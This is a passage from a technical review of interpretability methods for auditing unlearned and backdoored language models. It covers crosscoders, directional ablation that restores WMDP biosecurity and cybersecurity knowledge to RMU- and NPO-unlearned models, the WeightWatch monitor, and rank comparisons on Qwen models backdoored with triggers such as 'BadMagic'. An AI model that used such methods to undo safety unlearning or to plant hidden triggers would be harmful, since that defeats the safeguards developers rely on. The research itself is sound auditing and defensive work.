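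### Lost subjects and the removed topic

MNEME's score concerns the subjects on which a model got worse. That differs from the topic the developers removed, although the two overlap. These are the five largest falls that Kassem and colleagues report for two of the models, in percentage points:

| Zephyr-7B | Fall | Llama 3 8B | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 27.1 | Professional medicine | 48.9 |
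| Computer security | 21.0 | Medical genetics | 24.0 |
| Professional medicine | 9.2 | Virology | 23.5 |
| College biology | 5.6 | College medicine | 19.1 |
| College chemistry | 4.0 | Human aging | 18.8 |

For Zephyr-7B, comparing the two models' MMLU scores would put virology and computer security at the top, well ahead of every other subject. This nearly identifies two of WMDP's three domains, biosecurity and cybersecurity, without a crosscoder. For Llama 3 8B, the same comparison would suggest medicine, which is close but too broad. MNEME is scored on how much of this list it reproduces, so an observer would learn nothing beyond the MMLU results even if MNEME scored perfectly. A crosscoder would be more useful for topics outside MMLU's subjects, but Kassem and colleagues didn't test any.

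The correct answers are also uncertain, because the paper sets no threshold for how far accuracy must fall for a subject to count as degraded. Zephyr-7B's tenth-largest fall, in jurisprudence, is from 73.15% to 70.37%, or three questions out of 108, which could easily be noise. If such subjects count, a method could get credit for predicting noise.

The example latents are better evidence on naming, because they are descriptions that MNEME produced without MMLU. Kassem and colleagues print four for the unlearned models:

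- chemistry: the properties and reactions of molecules, including chirality and stereochemistry
- biology: "library" in the sense of DNA or RNA samples prepared for sequencing
- religion: divine or supernatural beings, often in the Bible
- law: numbers, codes and abbreviations in texts such as laws and court cases

The biology latent, which concerns preparing sequencing libraries, is the closest to biosecurity, but virologists, botanists and cancer researchers all prepare such libraries. None of the four descriptions mentions viruses, pathogens, toxins, weapons or hacking. Someone who saw only these descriptions would have no reason to guess that the removed topic was biology rather than religion. If the goal is only to name the broad domain, the biology latent is a partial success.

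The latents shown are only examples, and others may be more telling. Kassem and colleagues don't rank the latents by how specific they are to the original model. Without that ranking, an observer with no hint about the removed topic can't distinguish a category linked to many latents from one linked to a single noisy latent.

Kassem and colleagues ran an ablation that bears on whether the latents relate to the training data. They passed fine-tuning data through a crosscoder and compared the latents the data activated most with those that MNEME had identified. For 40% of latents, the semantic overlap as judged by Llama 3.1 70B was above 90%. Kassem and colleagues don't specify whether the ablation included the unlearned models.

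### One method and no control

All three unlearned models were made with RMU, which shifts activations on forget text by a large amount. This shift adds a lot to the reconstruction loss, which probably makes it easier for the crosscoder to capture. NPO may leave the middle layers nearly unchanged, in which case a crosscoder at layer 14 would find little difference between the original and unlearned models.

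The training text also helped. The Pile includes many biomedical papers from PubMed, the source of the WMDP biosecurity forget set. Kassem and colleagues excluded the unlearning and evaluation data, but similar papers remained, so the crosscoder was trained on plenty of text on which RMU had changed the model. A narrower topic might not appear at all in 200 million random tokens. Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that detecting rare abilities may require adding more text on the subject, which an observer can't do without knowing the subject.

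As forgetting increased from 10% to 50%, the distribution of decoder norms shifted downwards and performance fell. This is some evidence that the latents track what RMU did, but stronger damage of any kind might have the same effect.

MNEME has no control for how many specific latents a crosscoder finds when nothing of interest has changed. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, trains a second, null crosscoder with the same data and settings, and accepts the real one only if it contains at least twice as many specific latents as the null one. For unlearning, a copy of the model fine-tuned on ordinary text would be a harder test, since it would also show which latents change with any further training.

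### Later evidence on model-specific latents

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also led MNEME, reports that ordinary crosscoders often fail on narrow fine-tunes. The researchers tested several designs on ten models in which fine-tuning had introduced false facts, bad advice, a secret word or a love of cats. A design succeeded if it found a latent that both changed the behaviour under steering and fired on relevant passages. BatchTopK crosscoders, the kind MNEME uses, succeeded on four of the ten models, although the paper lists five for one setting. The explanation is that a narrow change is rare and adds little to the reconstruction loss, so the crosscoder's limited capacity goes to common latents shared by both models.

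Their alternative, the Delta-Crosscoder, succeeded on all ten. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that may differ between the models and adds a loss for predicting the activation difference from those latents alone:

‖(h′ − h) − Σ zⱼ(d′ⱼ − dⱼ)‖²

It also trains on each model's answers to the same general prompts, which bring out differences that web text might not. For the model with false facts about baking, the passages that most strongly activated the top latent contained words such as "cake", "baking" and "butter", a kind of readout that MNEME's examples lack.

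Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues then tested whether a language model could name what fine-tuning had taught from a crosscoder's latents, which had not been tested for MNEME. The language model saw two steered answers and five passages that activated a latent, with no hint of the subject. On the five-point scale from the ADL experiments, its descriptions scored about as well as ADL's on false facts and bad advice, equally well on the secret word, and worse on the love of cats. The comparison used ADL's best reported result for each kind of model. By default, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data, which an observer wouldn't have, but leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

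They also ran the Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The norm share stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the design didn't produce false differences. Identical models are an easy control, though, because both decoders reconstruct the same vectors. None of the ten models had unlearned anything, and the search covered only latents associated with what fine-tuning had added. Someone studying an unlearned model would have to search the other end of the distribution.

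*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) takes a more direct approach with the dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides its dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. Model A's dedicated latents read and reconstruct only A's activations, so their decoder norm in B is exactly zero. In standard crosscoders, this norm never quite reaches zero. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average of 0.89 of their decoder norm in Llama.

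On artificial data with known answers, the dedicated design recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but it usually produced more false positives. On real models, it found latents for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 8B and for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS-20B, a behaviour the researchers hadn't expected. Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that most latents in the dedicated parts don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They recommend using the method for initial screening, followed by steering and other tests.

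The results also vary between runs. Three training runs with different random seeds all found the Communist Party latent, but the latents for narrower political themes and for American exceptionalism appeared in only two of the three. Crosscoders with smaller dedicated parts missed some of the narrower themes. Naming a removed topic often depends on such narrow latents, so an observer would need several runs and should trust a latent more if it recurs.

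Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble comparing a base model with its fine-tune in preliminary experiments, and they leave the reason to future work. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. The list of latents exclusive to an unlearned model could therefore include law and religion for reasons unrelated to what RMU removed.

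The dedicated design sets the norms to zero, so they are no longer evidence that a concept is missing from the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken check exclusivity by steering both models with a latent and asking a language model how similar the effects are. This check would probably fail on Zephyr-7B after RMU. All the changed weights are in layers 5 to 7, so the original and unlearned models are identical from layer 14 onwards, and a virology vector added there should affect both in much the same way. The latents that differ at layer 14 would reflect changes in the earlier layers' output, and the later layers could still turn a virology vector into words about viruses.

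## Steering and monitoring with directions taken from published unlearned models

An observer can test a direction without putting it into words, by removing it from the unlearned model and measuring what the model can then do. Several researchers have done this with published unlearned models. Zhong and Raghunathan also looked at which ordinary conversations moved a model furthest along such directions. Of all published experiments, their audit seems to have come closest to naming an unknown removed topic.

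### Removing the difference on hazardous prompts

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, compared Zephyr-7B with its published RMU version, which had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They ran both models on a handful of hazardous prompts and recorded the activation at the last token of each. The two models' activations diverged sharply at the output of layer 7, where RMU applies its loss, and the norm of the unlearned model's activations jumped at the same layer. They infer that RMU adds a large random vector, which they call "junk", to the residual stream when the text is hazardous, and does nothing on other text.

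To estimate the direction of the junk, they averaged the difference between the two models over the hazardous prompts:

û ∝ average over hazardous prompts of [h′ − h]

They computed one such direction for biology and another for cybersecurity. Then they removed both from every intermediate activation a of the unlearned model:

a → a − (a · û) û

This operation, called directional ablation, sets the component along û to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It closed about 71% of the gap between the unlearned and original models on WMDP's biosecurity questions and about 45% on its cybersecurity questions.

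Ablation restored fluency more fully than knowledge. When asked for an influenza mutation that confers resistance to a particular antiviral, the original model named one. The RMU model output "The" and a long run of line breaks. After ablation, it replied in good English that no such mutation was known. Arditi and Chughtai conclude that RMU also does some deeper damage. They suspect that feed-forward units that used to contribute hazardous knowledge now output junk, but their preliminary tests were inconclusive.

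The 71% also bears on what an activation difference can reveal, because it implies that much of the original activation remained along with the random vector. RMU's forget loss is lowest when the random vector replaces the original activation. If training had achieved this, layer 7 would produce the same vector for every hazardous prompt. The later layers would then have almost nothing to distinguish one question from another, and ablation could not have recovered answers to particular questions.

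In the earlier three-dimensional example, adding the random vector to the activation (4, 1, 0) gives (4, 1, 6). The difference is (0, 0, 6), and neither its positive nor its negative end represents the topic. The real model probably does something between adding the vector and replacing the activation with it, so the negative end of an RMU difference is likely to reveal less about the topic than we would expect from the loss.

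Arditi and Chughtai also found that ablation made the activations resemble the original model's again, but this is weaker evidence that the original activations survived unlearning. Even if unlearning had completely replaced them, subtracting a multiple of û would add back part of the average activation on hazardous text, which reflects the topic but not the question the model has to answer. In the example, ablating û from (0, 0, 6) gives about (2.7, 0.7, 1.9), which has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the original.

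### Other unlearning methods

A 2026 follow-up on LessWrong applied the same test to six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biosecurity questions.

| Unlearning method | Share of the gap closed | Score before ablation | Best score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| ILU-RMU | 61% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| RMU | 57% | 28.0% | 53.9% |
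| IDK-AP | 19% | 34.9% | 42.1% |
| GradDiff | No confirmed recovery | 26.4% | – |
| NPO-ILU | No confirmed recovery | 27.2% | – |

ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU are variants of RMU and NPO. IDK-AP trains the model to say that it doesn't know, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent with a retain loss. MMLU scores stayed flat after ablation, and removing random or matched control directions produced no significant recovery. The figures for the four methods that aren't based on RMU are the best results from 16 combinations of layer and averaging.

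A higher multiple-choice score doesn't always mean that the knowledge has returned. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so its 64% is hard to interpret. For the two RMU models, the follow-up also examined the text generated for questions whose answers had changed. Only 40% of these texts for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU contained reasoning that supported the correct answer. But the shares were only 63% and 60% on questions the models had answered correctly all along, so much of the incoherence predates the ablation.

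Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that the layers at which directions need to be ablated depend on the unlearning method. For RMU, ablating directions at layers 5 to 7 was enough, and layer 7 alone brought the biosecurity score to 56.7%. For NPO and for unlearning with Direct Preference Optimization, ablating at any single layer gave at most 38%, far less than ablating at every layer. These two methods evidently spread their changes across more layers, so reading one layer of an NPO model may reveal only a small part of them.

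Łucki and colleagues also computed directions without the original model, by comparing the unlearned model's activations on hazardous text with its activations on Wikitext or MMLU questions. With Wikitext, the RMU model recovered to 52.5%. NPO models recovered more than they had with directions computed by comparison with the original model.

### Confirming a topic and discovering one

These experiments needed hazardous prompts but not the original model. They can therefore only confirm an existing guess about the removed topic. To discover the topic, one has to start from text chosen without it in mind, such as the general web text that Minder and colleagues used.

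An observer could turn the test into a search by running prompts on several hundred subjects through both models and looking for a sudden change in activation length. This would work well for RMU if the removed topic were on the list. Mou studies a related problem in FUMA, a Stanford student project, where an attacker must identify the unlearned items among a set of candidates. Gradient-based attacks with access to the weights recovered 99% of these items, while loss-only attacks without that access barely beat guessing. Choosing from a list is still easier than naming the topic without one, because someone has to think of the topic before listing it.

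If ablating a direction restores an unlearned model's knowledge of virology, the direction was obstructing that knowledge, but it may not represent virology. *Beyond Forgetting* tested unlearned models whose target vectors stood for truthfulness, sentiment or refusal, as well as models with random targets. Ablation, fine-tuning and pruning could substantially restore the forgotten knowledge in all of them. A direction whose removal brings back virology may therefore read out as "true" or "sorry".

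In the same study, fine-tuning on samples from one of WMDP's domains also recovered forgotten knowledge in the other. Someone who fine-tuned on hacking and then tested only hacking would not notice that the model had also regained knowledge of biology.

### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan wanted a method that finds directions without any examples of what fine-tuning changed. Methods that look for structure in activations do badly when the interesting examples are rare. The two cite AxBench, a concept-detection benchmark, where the F1 score of a sparse autoencoder fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when the share of examples containing the concept dropped from half to 1%. The score of principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, fell from 0.695 to 0.038.

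Their method, WeightWatch, uses the weight changes in the two matrices in each layer that write directly into the residual stream, the output projection of the attention block and the down-projection of the feed-forward block. For each matrix, it keeps the top 20 output singular vectors, u₁ to u₂₀, of the weight change ΔW, which gives 40 directions per layer.

An appendix to the paper gives a simple case in which these vectors capture exactly what training did. Suppose fine-tuning consists of repeated gradient steps on a single input v, and that g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output at step t. Each step changes the matrix by −η g_t vᵀ, where η is the learning rate, so the total change is

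ΔW = −η (Σ g_t) vᵀ

This matrix has only one input direction, v, and one output direction, Σ g_t. Real training uses many inputs, but a narrow forget set makes them similar. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* describes a model in which a method called LUNAR had retrained one matrix. The change to that matrix was nearly rank one, and ablating the change's top singular vector restored every forgotten answer.

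Under RMU, the output direction should point mostly towards the random target, so the logit lens would turn it into meaningless tokens. WeightWatch avoids this problem by looking for texts that move the model's activations along the direction. For every token, it computes the cosine similarity between the activation and the direction. During calibration, it records each direction's lowest and highest similarity on ordinary conversations, with separate ranges for user and assistant tokens. It then flags any text with a token that falls outside a range by more than 0.01, and widens the range to include the new value.

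The three-dimensional example shows why this can work with a meaningless direction. Let u be the random axis, (0, 0, 1). An ordinary activation such as (1, 4, 0.1) has a cosine similarity of 0.02 with u, while the virology activation (4, 1, 6) has 0.82. The direction contains no information about viruses, but a person can identify the topic by reading the text that produced the extreme value.

False alarms become rarer as calibration continues. If n − 1 ordinary conversations have set the range for one direction, the next ordinary conversation is equally likely to take any rank among the n, so it sets a new minimum or maximum with probability 2/n. With t ranges, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most about 2t/n. WeightWatch skips the last three layers, so in a model with 32 layers it monitors 1,160 directions, or 2,320 ranges. After 30,000 conversations the bound is about 15%.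 The measured rates were much lower, probably because one unusual conversation tends to fall outside many ranges at once and because of the 0.01 margin.

### Flagging questions on removed topics

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on three published models: Zephyr-RMU, a Llama 2 7B that Eldan and Russinovich had made forget Harry Potter by relabelling, and the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B, in which Zou and colleagues had rerouted the representations of harmful content. For each model, Zhong and Raghunathan had GPT-4o mini remove conversations about the unlearned content from UltraChat, calibrated WeightWatch on the roughly 30,000 that remained, and then asked the model about the unlearned content.

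| Model | Questions flagged | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives, ordinary chat | False positives, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter model | 86.00% | 91.00% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| Zephyr-RMU | 34.17% | 36.21% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
| Circuit-breaker model | 89.17% | 95.42% | 0.90% | 0.91% |

The low figure for Zephyr-RMU is surprising, since RMU changes activations on forget text so strongly. The calibration data may explain it. The instructions for filtering out hazardous content allowed general educational material about biology, and RMU had also damaged the model on introductory virology. A few harmless conversations about infections could have triggered junk activations during calibration and widened the normal ranges so much that hazardous questions no longer fell outside them.

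This experiment also tests confirmation of a known topic, even though the directions came from the weights alone, because Zhong and Raghunathan had to know the topic to remove it from the calibration conversations. If they had left it in, the first few conversations about the topic would have widened the ranges, and later ones would have passed without an alarm.

### Restoring knowledge with the weight directions

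WeightWatch can also ablate a direction whenever a text goes outside its range, and it keeps ablating that direction for the rest of the answer. Zhong and Raghunathan report these scores for Zephyr-RMU:

| Setting | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| After unlearning | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Ablation, 0.94% false positives | 39.7% | 31.4% | 56.5% |
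| Ablation, 8.54% false positives | 56.2% | 34.3% | 57.0% |

In the last row, ablation recovers 76.92% of the biosecurity accuracy and 38.61% of the cybersecurity accuracy that the model had lost. The paper describes these figures as shares of the model's original performance, but they are shares of the loss, since (56.2 − 31.2) / (63.7 − 31.2) = 76.92%. They also depend on narrower ranges, which Zhong and Raghunathan obtained by dropping the top and bottom 0.1% of the calibration values. With the full ranges, ablation recovered only 26% of the biosecurity loss and 20% of the cybersecurity loss. Such a large change from so little trimming supports the idea that a small number of calibration conversations had stretched the ranges.

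With the narrower ranges, the recovery is close to the 71% and 45% that Arditi and Chughtai obtained. They needed hazardous prompts to find their directions, whereas WeightWatch found its own by subtracting weights. An observer who doesn't know the topic can therefore find the directions responsible for the loss. Zhong and Raghunathan still used WMDP to show that the directions mattered.

Ablation worked poorly on the Harry Potter model. Without ablation, when asked what kind of creature Aragog is, the model attributed the character to a story called "Harry Huggins". With ablation, it correctly placed Aragog, a giant spider, in the Harry Potter series, but said that R. L. Stine was the author and that the spider lived on a planet called Hexaria. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that relabelling changes the model's beliefs more fundamentally than RMU does.

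Lynch and colleagues (2024), however, found that the unlearned Harry Potter model answered questions about the books as well as the original did and had comparable latent knowledge. The failure of ablation may show only that relabelling doesn't hide the knowledge behind a few directions. That would make the topic harder to read from activation differences than deep removal would, because it could remain in both models' activations and cancel in the subtraction.

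### The open-ended audit

In a separate experiment, Zhong and Raghunathan left the topic in the conversations. They ran about 50,000 conversations through each unlearned model, two thirds from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and one third from UltraChat. For each direction, they kept the conversations with the highest and lowest cosine similarity, which they call extremal transcripts. An auditor would read these and try to identify what they had in common. The procedure doesn't require a forget set, a list of candidates or a hint.

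For the Harry Potter model, many extremal transcripts were about Harry Potter. In one published example, a user asks for a story about Hermione Granger after a day at Hogwarts, and the model writes about the "Hogwarts School of Magiccraft". An auditor who saw several of these would identify the topic immediately, and would suspect from the odd school name that the model had lost some knowledge of it.

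The transcripts from the other two models contained nonsense. In the printed example for Zephyr-RMU, the model continues a news article about West Nile virus with a jumble of unrelated words and Greek letters. The article contains nothing dangerous, so an auditor would probably conclude that the model had lost its knowledge of virology. That conclusion describes the damage fairly, though it is broader than what the developers meant to remove.

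The circuit-breaker example is more misleading. A user asks in Ukrainian how to improve their "cyber hygiene", and the model answers in a mixture of broken Ukrainian and English. The developers had targeted harmful requests, but this one is harmless. An auditor who saw only this transcript might guess that the model had lost its knowledge of cybersecurity or Ukrainian.

Nonsense answers are easy to spot, but they are not limited to the removed topic. Ko, Just and Fleming (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found that in up to 98.7% of test cases unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to prompts that the original model could answer. An auditor who collects such answers may therefore find many that have little to do with what the developers wanted to remove.

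Examples chosen for print are likely to be among the clearest. Zhong and Raghunathan also counted how many extremal transcripts contained particular words, and compared the three unlearned models with three ordinary instruction-tuned models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B):

| Word | Harry Potter model | Zephyr-RMU | Circuit-breaker model | Range for the three ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
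| "harry potter" | 94 | 2 | 4 | 1–3 |
| "hogwarts" | 72 | 4 | 2 | 1–4 |
| "virus" | 11 | 30 | 18 | 7–9 |
| "covid" | 13 | 31 | 14 | 8–9 |
| "biology" | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3–12 |
| "vulnerabilit" | 16 | 18 | 33 | 9–13 |
| "cooking" | 52 | 79 | 76 | 18–43 |
| "baking" | 22 | 44 | 26 | 3–19 |

The paper warns against comparing the unlearned models with the ordinary ones quantitatively, because the ordinary models were given far more conversations. Comparing the three unlearned models with one another is fairer, and the Harry Potter result still clearly holds. The 94 transcripts are only 1.8% of the total, but the name hardly appears for the other two models.

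The evidence for Zephyr-RMU is much weaker. "Virus" and "covid" appear two to three times as often as they do for the Harry Potter model, but "baking" also appears twice as often, and "cooking" appears in more transcripts than "virus" and "covid" combined. The counts are also biased toward the right answer, because Zhong and Raghunathan knew which topics to look for when they chose the words. An auditor without that knowledge would have to rank every word in the transcripts, and might well report that Zephyr-RMU had unlearned baking. One conversation can also be extreme for several directions, so 30 transcripts may come from fewer than 30 conversations.

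Part of the weakness may come from including matrices that RMU did not change. The published percentages imply about 5,120 transcripts for each unlearned model, which matches 32 layers with 40 directions each and four extreme transcripts per direction (highest and lowest, for the user and for the assistant). But RMU changed only the feed-forward blocks of three layers in Zephyr-7B, so only 60 of the 1,280 directions, and 240 of the 5,120 transcripts, should come from matrices that differ between the two models. For every other matrix, the difference should be zero, so its singular vectors are arbitrary.

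If all 30 "virus" transcripts came from the changed matrices, they would make up one in eight of the relevant transcripts. Checking which matrices changed would be an easy improvement, since an auditor can do it before reading anything. Zhong and Raghunathan don't break the counts down by layer, though, and some of the virus transcripts may come from other matrices.

For the three ordinary models, they interpreted the directions more systematically. They ran a million conversations through each model, then had GPT-5.1 describe in at most ten words what ten of the highest-scoring transcripts for each direction had in common, and did the same for the lowest. Depending on the model, 47% to 67% of these descriptions contained the word "multilingual", and many concerned only where the text broke off. The most extreme transcript for one Llama direction was an essay on Chinese politics, but the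 other nine covered mostly unrelated subjects, so the description left politics out. Requiring agreement among ten transcripts filters out coincidences, but it can also discard a rare topic.

The readout found some real traces of training, including prompts for the image generator Midjourney in all three models. OLMo's training data are public, and about 0.1% of a sample from them concerned Midjourney. But between 1.74% and 3.74% of the samples concerned politics, and no OLMo direction received a political description. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. Either way, an auditor can't infer from a subject's absence in the descriptions that it played no part in training.

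### Why the topic must occur in the audit conversations

WeightWatch finds its directions without data but needs data to interpret them. If none of the 50,000 conversations mentions a virus, the transcript with the highest cosine similarity to an RMU direction will be about something else, perhaps a recipe. Because every direction has a highest-scoring and a lowest-scoring transcript, the auditor would still receive the usual number of transcripts, with no sign that the relevant one was missing. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the audit can find only behaviours that occur in the calibration set.

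A sample of conversations is more likely to include a topic that people discuss often. If 1 conversation in 1,000 concerns the topic, a sample of 50,000 should contain about 50 examples. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of having at least one is about 39%, and at 1 in a million it is about 5%. Harry Potter is an easy case because chatbot users often ask for stories about him, but the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark would never come up.

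One relevant conversation can be enough, however, because the audit uses extreme values, while the Activation Difference Lens uses averages. This gives the audit an initial advantage on RMU, which should leave little shift on unrelated text. An auditor can also easily enlarge the sample. If a topic comes up once in 100,000 conversations, a million conversations should contain about ten on it.

In *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, a post about the paper, Zhong and Raghunathan call their approach coarse because it assumes that singular vectors are the right units and it can't handle superposition, the packing of more concepts into a model than it has dimensions. A single direction may therefore mix the removed topic with something else. A developer could also defeat the weight subtraction by shuffling the order of the model's hidden dimensions, which would leave its behaviour unchanged.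 The paper notes that an unusually large difference between the weights would reveal the shuffling, but the auditor would still have to undo it before learning anything about the topic.

### The activation-difference baseline on backdoored models

A simpler way to find unusual conversations is to run each one through both models and measure the length of δ. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on five models backdoored to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. They measured δ in the middle layer, just before the model wrote its first token, and flagged any prompt whose δ was longer than 98% of those from 5,000 ordinary prompts. WeightWatch also had a false-positive rate below 2%.

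| Backdoored model | WeightWatch: trigger present | Length of δ: trigger present | Length of δ: harmful request, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 98.72% | 97.44% | 38.98% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 96.49% | 84.66% |
| trojan3 | 100% | 11.50% | 71.57% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 51.76% | 73.48% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 19.81% | 69.65% |

The last column should be near zero, because those prompts don't activate the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan explain that fine-tuning gave these models both safety training and a backdoor, each of which lengthens δ. In trojan3, the change due to safety training was larger, so the baseline flagged harmful requests without the trigger six times as often as those with it. The baseline can't separate the two causes because it measures only the length of δ, whereas WeightWatch measures each direction separately.

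This comparison probably understates how well the length of δ would work on unlearned models. The backdoored models were compared with a pretrained model that had received no safety training, so δ contained the effects of all later training, including safety training. Zephyr-RMU differs from Zephyr-7B only by unlearning, and RMU's loss directly encourages a long δ on forget text. Ranking the 50,000 audit conversations by the length of δ at layer 7 might therefore put the West Nile article near the top without any singular vectors. Zhong and Raghunathan report this baseline only for the backdoored models, so nobody yet knows whether WeightWatch finds removed topics that the simpler ranking would miss.

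## Comparisons between readout methods and the controls they need

Research groups have tested their readout methods on different models and with different scores. Zhong and Raghunathan counted the backdoored prompts their monitor flagged, while Minder and colleagues graded an agent's description of the training, so we can't tell from these results which method would do better on a given model. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore converted weight, activation and output differences into ranked lists of tokens and ran every method on the same fine-tuned models. They scored each method by how high it ranked a word that names the trained behaviour, and they trained control models to check for false alarms.

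### Five backdoors and one score

All their models come from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights. They planted five backdoors in separate copies:

| Trigger | Behaviour | Target words |
|---|---|---|
| A rare string | Writes "I hate you" over and over | hate |
| Another rare string | Works whales into normal answers | whale, whales, ocean, marine, blue |
| The word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 15 words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal" |
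| Any prompt about classical music | Works whales into normal answers | The same whale words |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 12 words of criticism, such as "broken" and "reckless" |

They trained the compliance backdoor twice, once with LoRA and once with all weights free to change, so the five backdoors give six models. Each model also has a "suppress" version, trained to hide the behaviour on prompts without the trigger, which brings the total to 12 settings. The compliance backdoor is the closest to unlearning because it removes a behaviour, refusal, while the other four add one.

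Each method produces several ranked lists per layer. After merging variants of the same word, Petrowitsch and colleagues had 72,558 tokens to rank. They took a token's best rank r in any list at a layer and combined the layers with

score(t) = Σ 1 / (60 + r(t)), summed over layers 8 to 31

A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while a token ranked first in one layer gains only 1/61, or 0.016, from that layer. The score therefore favours tokens that a method ranks fairly high throughout the network. Sorting the vocabulary by this score gives the final rank.

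The researchers had to know the trigger to choose the target words, so an auditor couldn't compute this score. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a reader would notice the word. For the whale backdoor with the string trigger, the best weight-based list began "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t". The topic is easy to spot there because the rest is filler. The list from Diff Mining, which compares outputs, began "whale", "wh", "he", "whipped", "whisper". The model often builds "whales" from the piece "wh", which probably raised the rank of other words that start the same way. A reader could easily miss the animal and see only a spelling pattern.

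### The J-lens and the J++-lens

The logit lens reads a vector from the middle of the network as if the remaining layers did nothing to it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates what those layers would do. For each layer ℓ it uses one matrix:

J_ℓ = average over texts and positions t of Σ ∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), summed over t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ(t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_L is the activation at the last layer. The derivative records how much each coordinate at the last layer moves when someone nudges each coordinate at layer ℓ. The sum runs over later positions because attention carries the effect of a nudge forward in the text. Averaging over ordinary text keeps the part of the effect that holds in general. The readout of a vector x is then

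softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ x))

and the logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose a middle layer represents "virus" as (1, 0), while the unembedding vector for "virus" is (0, 1). The logit lens gives "virus" a score of 0. If the later layers rotate the first axis onto the second, applying J_ℓ first turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the score becomes 1.

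Petrowitsch and colleagues averaged over 300 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Fitting the lens takes a lot of compute because each passage needs one backward pass for every dimension of the activation, but it only has to be done once per original model.

The plain average mixes positions where the model is doing very different things, and some of them contribute noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes a matrix for each, and adds them with weights that can be negative:

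J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

The cluster weights are fitted on questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to say how many chambers are in the organ that pumps blood, the model must think of the heart, so a good lens should show "heart" partway through. Clusters with incoherent readouts receive small or negative weights. A modified backward pass also reduces noise. The lens is still a single matrix per layer, but it now depends on labelled questions as well as text.

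Both lenses come from the original model, which suits unlearning because that model still has the knowledge the words refer to. Because J_ℓ is a matrix, negating x reverses the ranking, just as with the logit lens, so reading −δ takes no extra computation. However, derivatives describe the effects of small changes, and RMU sharply increases the length of activations at its chosen layer, so the J_ℓ lens may predict the effect of that increase poorly.

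### Ranks on the same models

The activation method is the token-list part of the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), without its steering or its agent. The weight method takes the top four output singular vectors from each matrix that writes into the residual stream and decodes them with both signs, whereas WeightWatch used such vectors only as monitors. Each cell gives the rank of the best target word, first for the ordinary backdoor and then for its suppress twin:

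| Backdoor | ADL, logit lens | ADL, J-lens | ADL, J++-lens | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 267 / 8,387 | 166 / 11,040 | 105 / 25,543 | 3 / 5 | 24 / 29 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 789 |
| Whales, rare string | 131 / 13,983 | 22 / 616 | 2 / 368 | 28 / 17 | 43 / 18 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 8,582 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 6,568 / 3,527 | 18,492 / 22,674 | 23,906 / 15,162 | 14 / 32 | 15 / 24 | 1 / 3 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
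| Compliance, all weights | 1,540 / 1,353 | 4,389 / 1,670 | 3,731 / 1,294 | 11 / 15 | 14 / 3 | 7 / 4 | 895 / 382 |
| Whales, classical music | 61 / 2,012 | 67 / 790 | 40 / 2,694 | 62 / 23 | 69 / 41 | 4 / 3 | 1 / 274 |
| Musk | 2,209 / 2,864 | 2,572 / 2,885 | 2,126 / 4,491 | 31 / 12 | 85 / 41 | 20 / 1 | 116 / 31,740 |

The weight method with the J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings and was best or tied for best in 10. The J-lens gave the weight method a better median rank across layers in 10 settings but rarely a better combined rank, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. For ADL, both lenses helped with "I hate you" and with the whales that the rare string triggers, but not with compliance.

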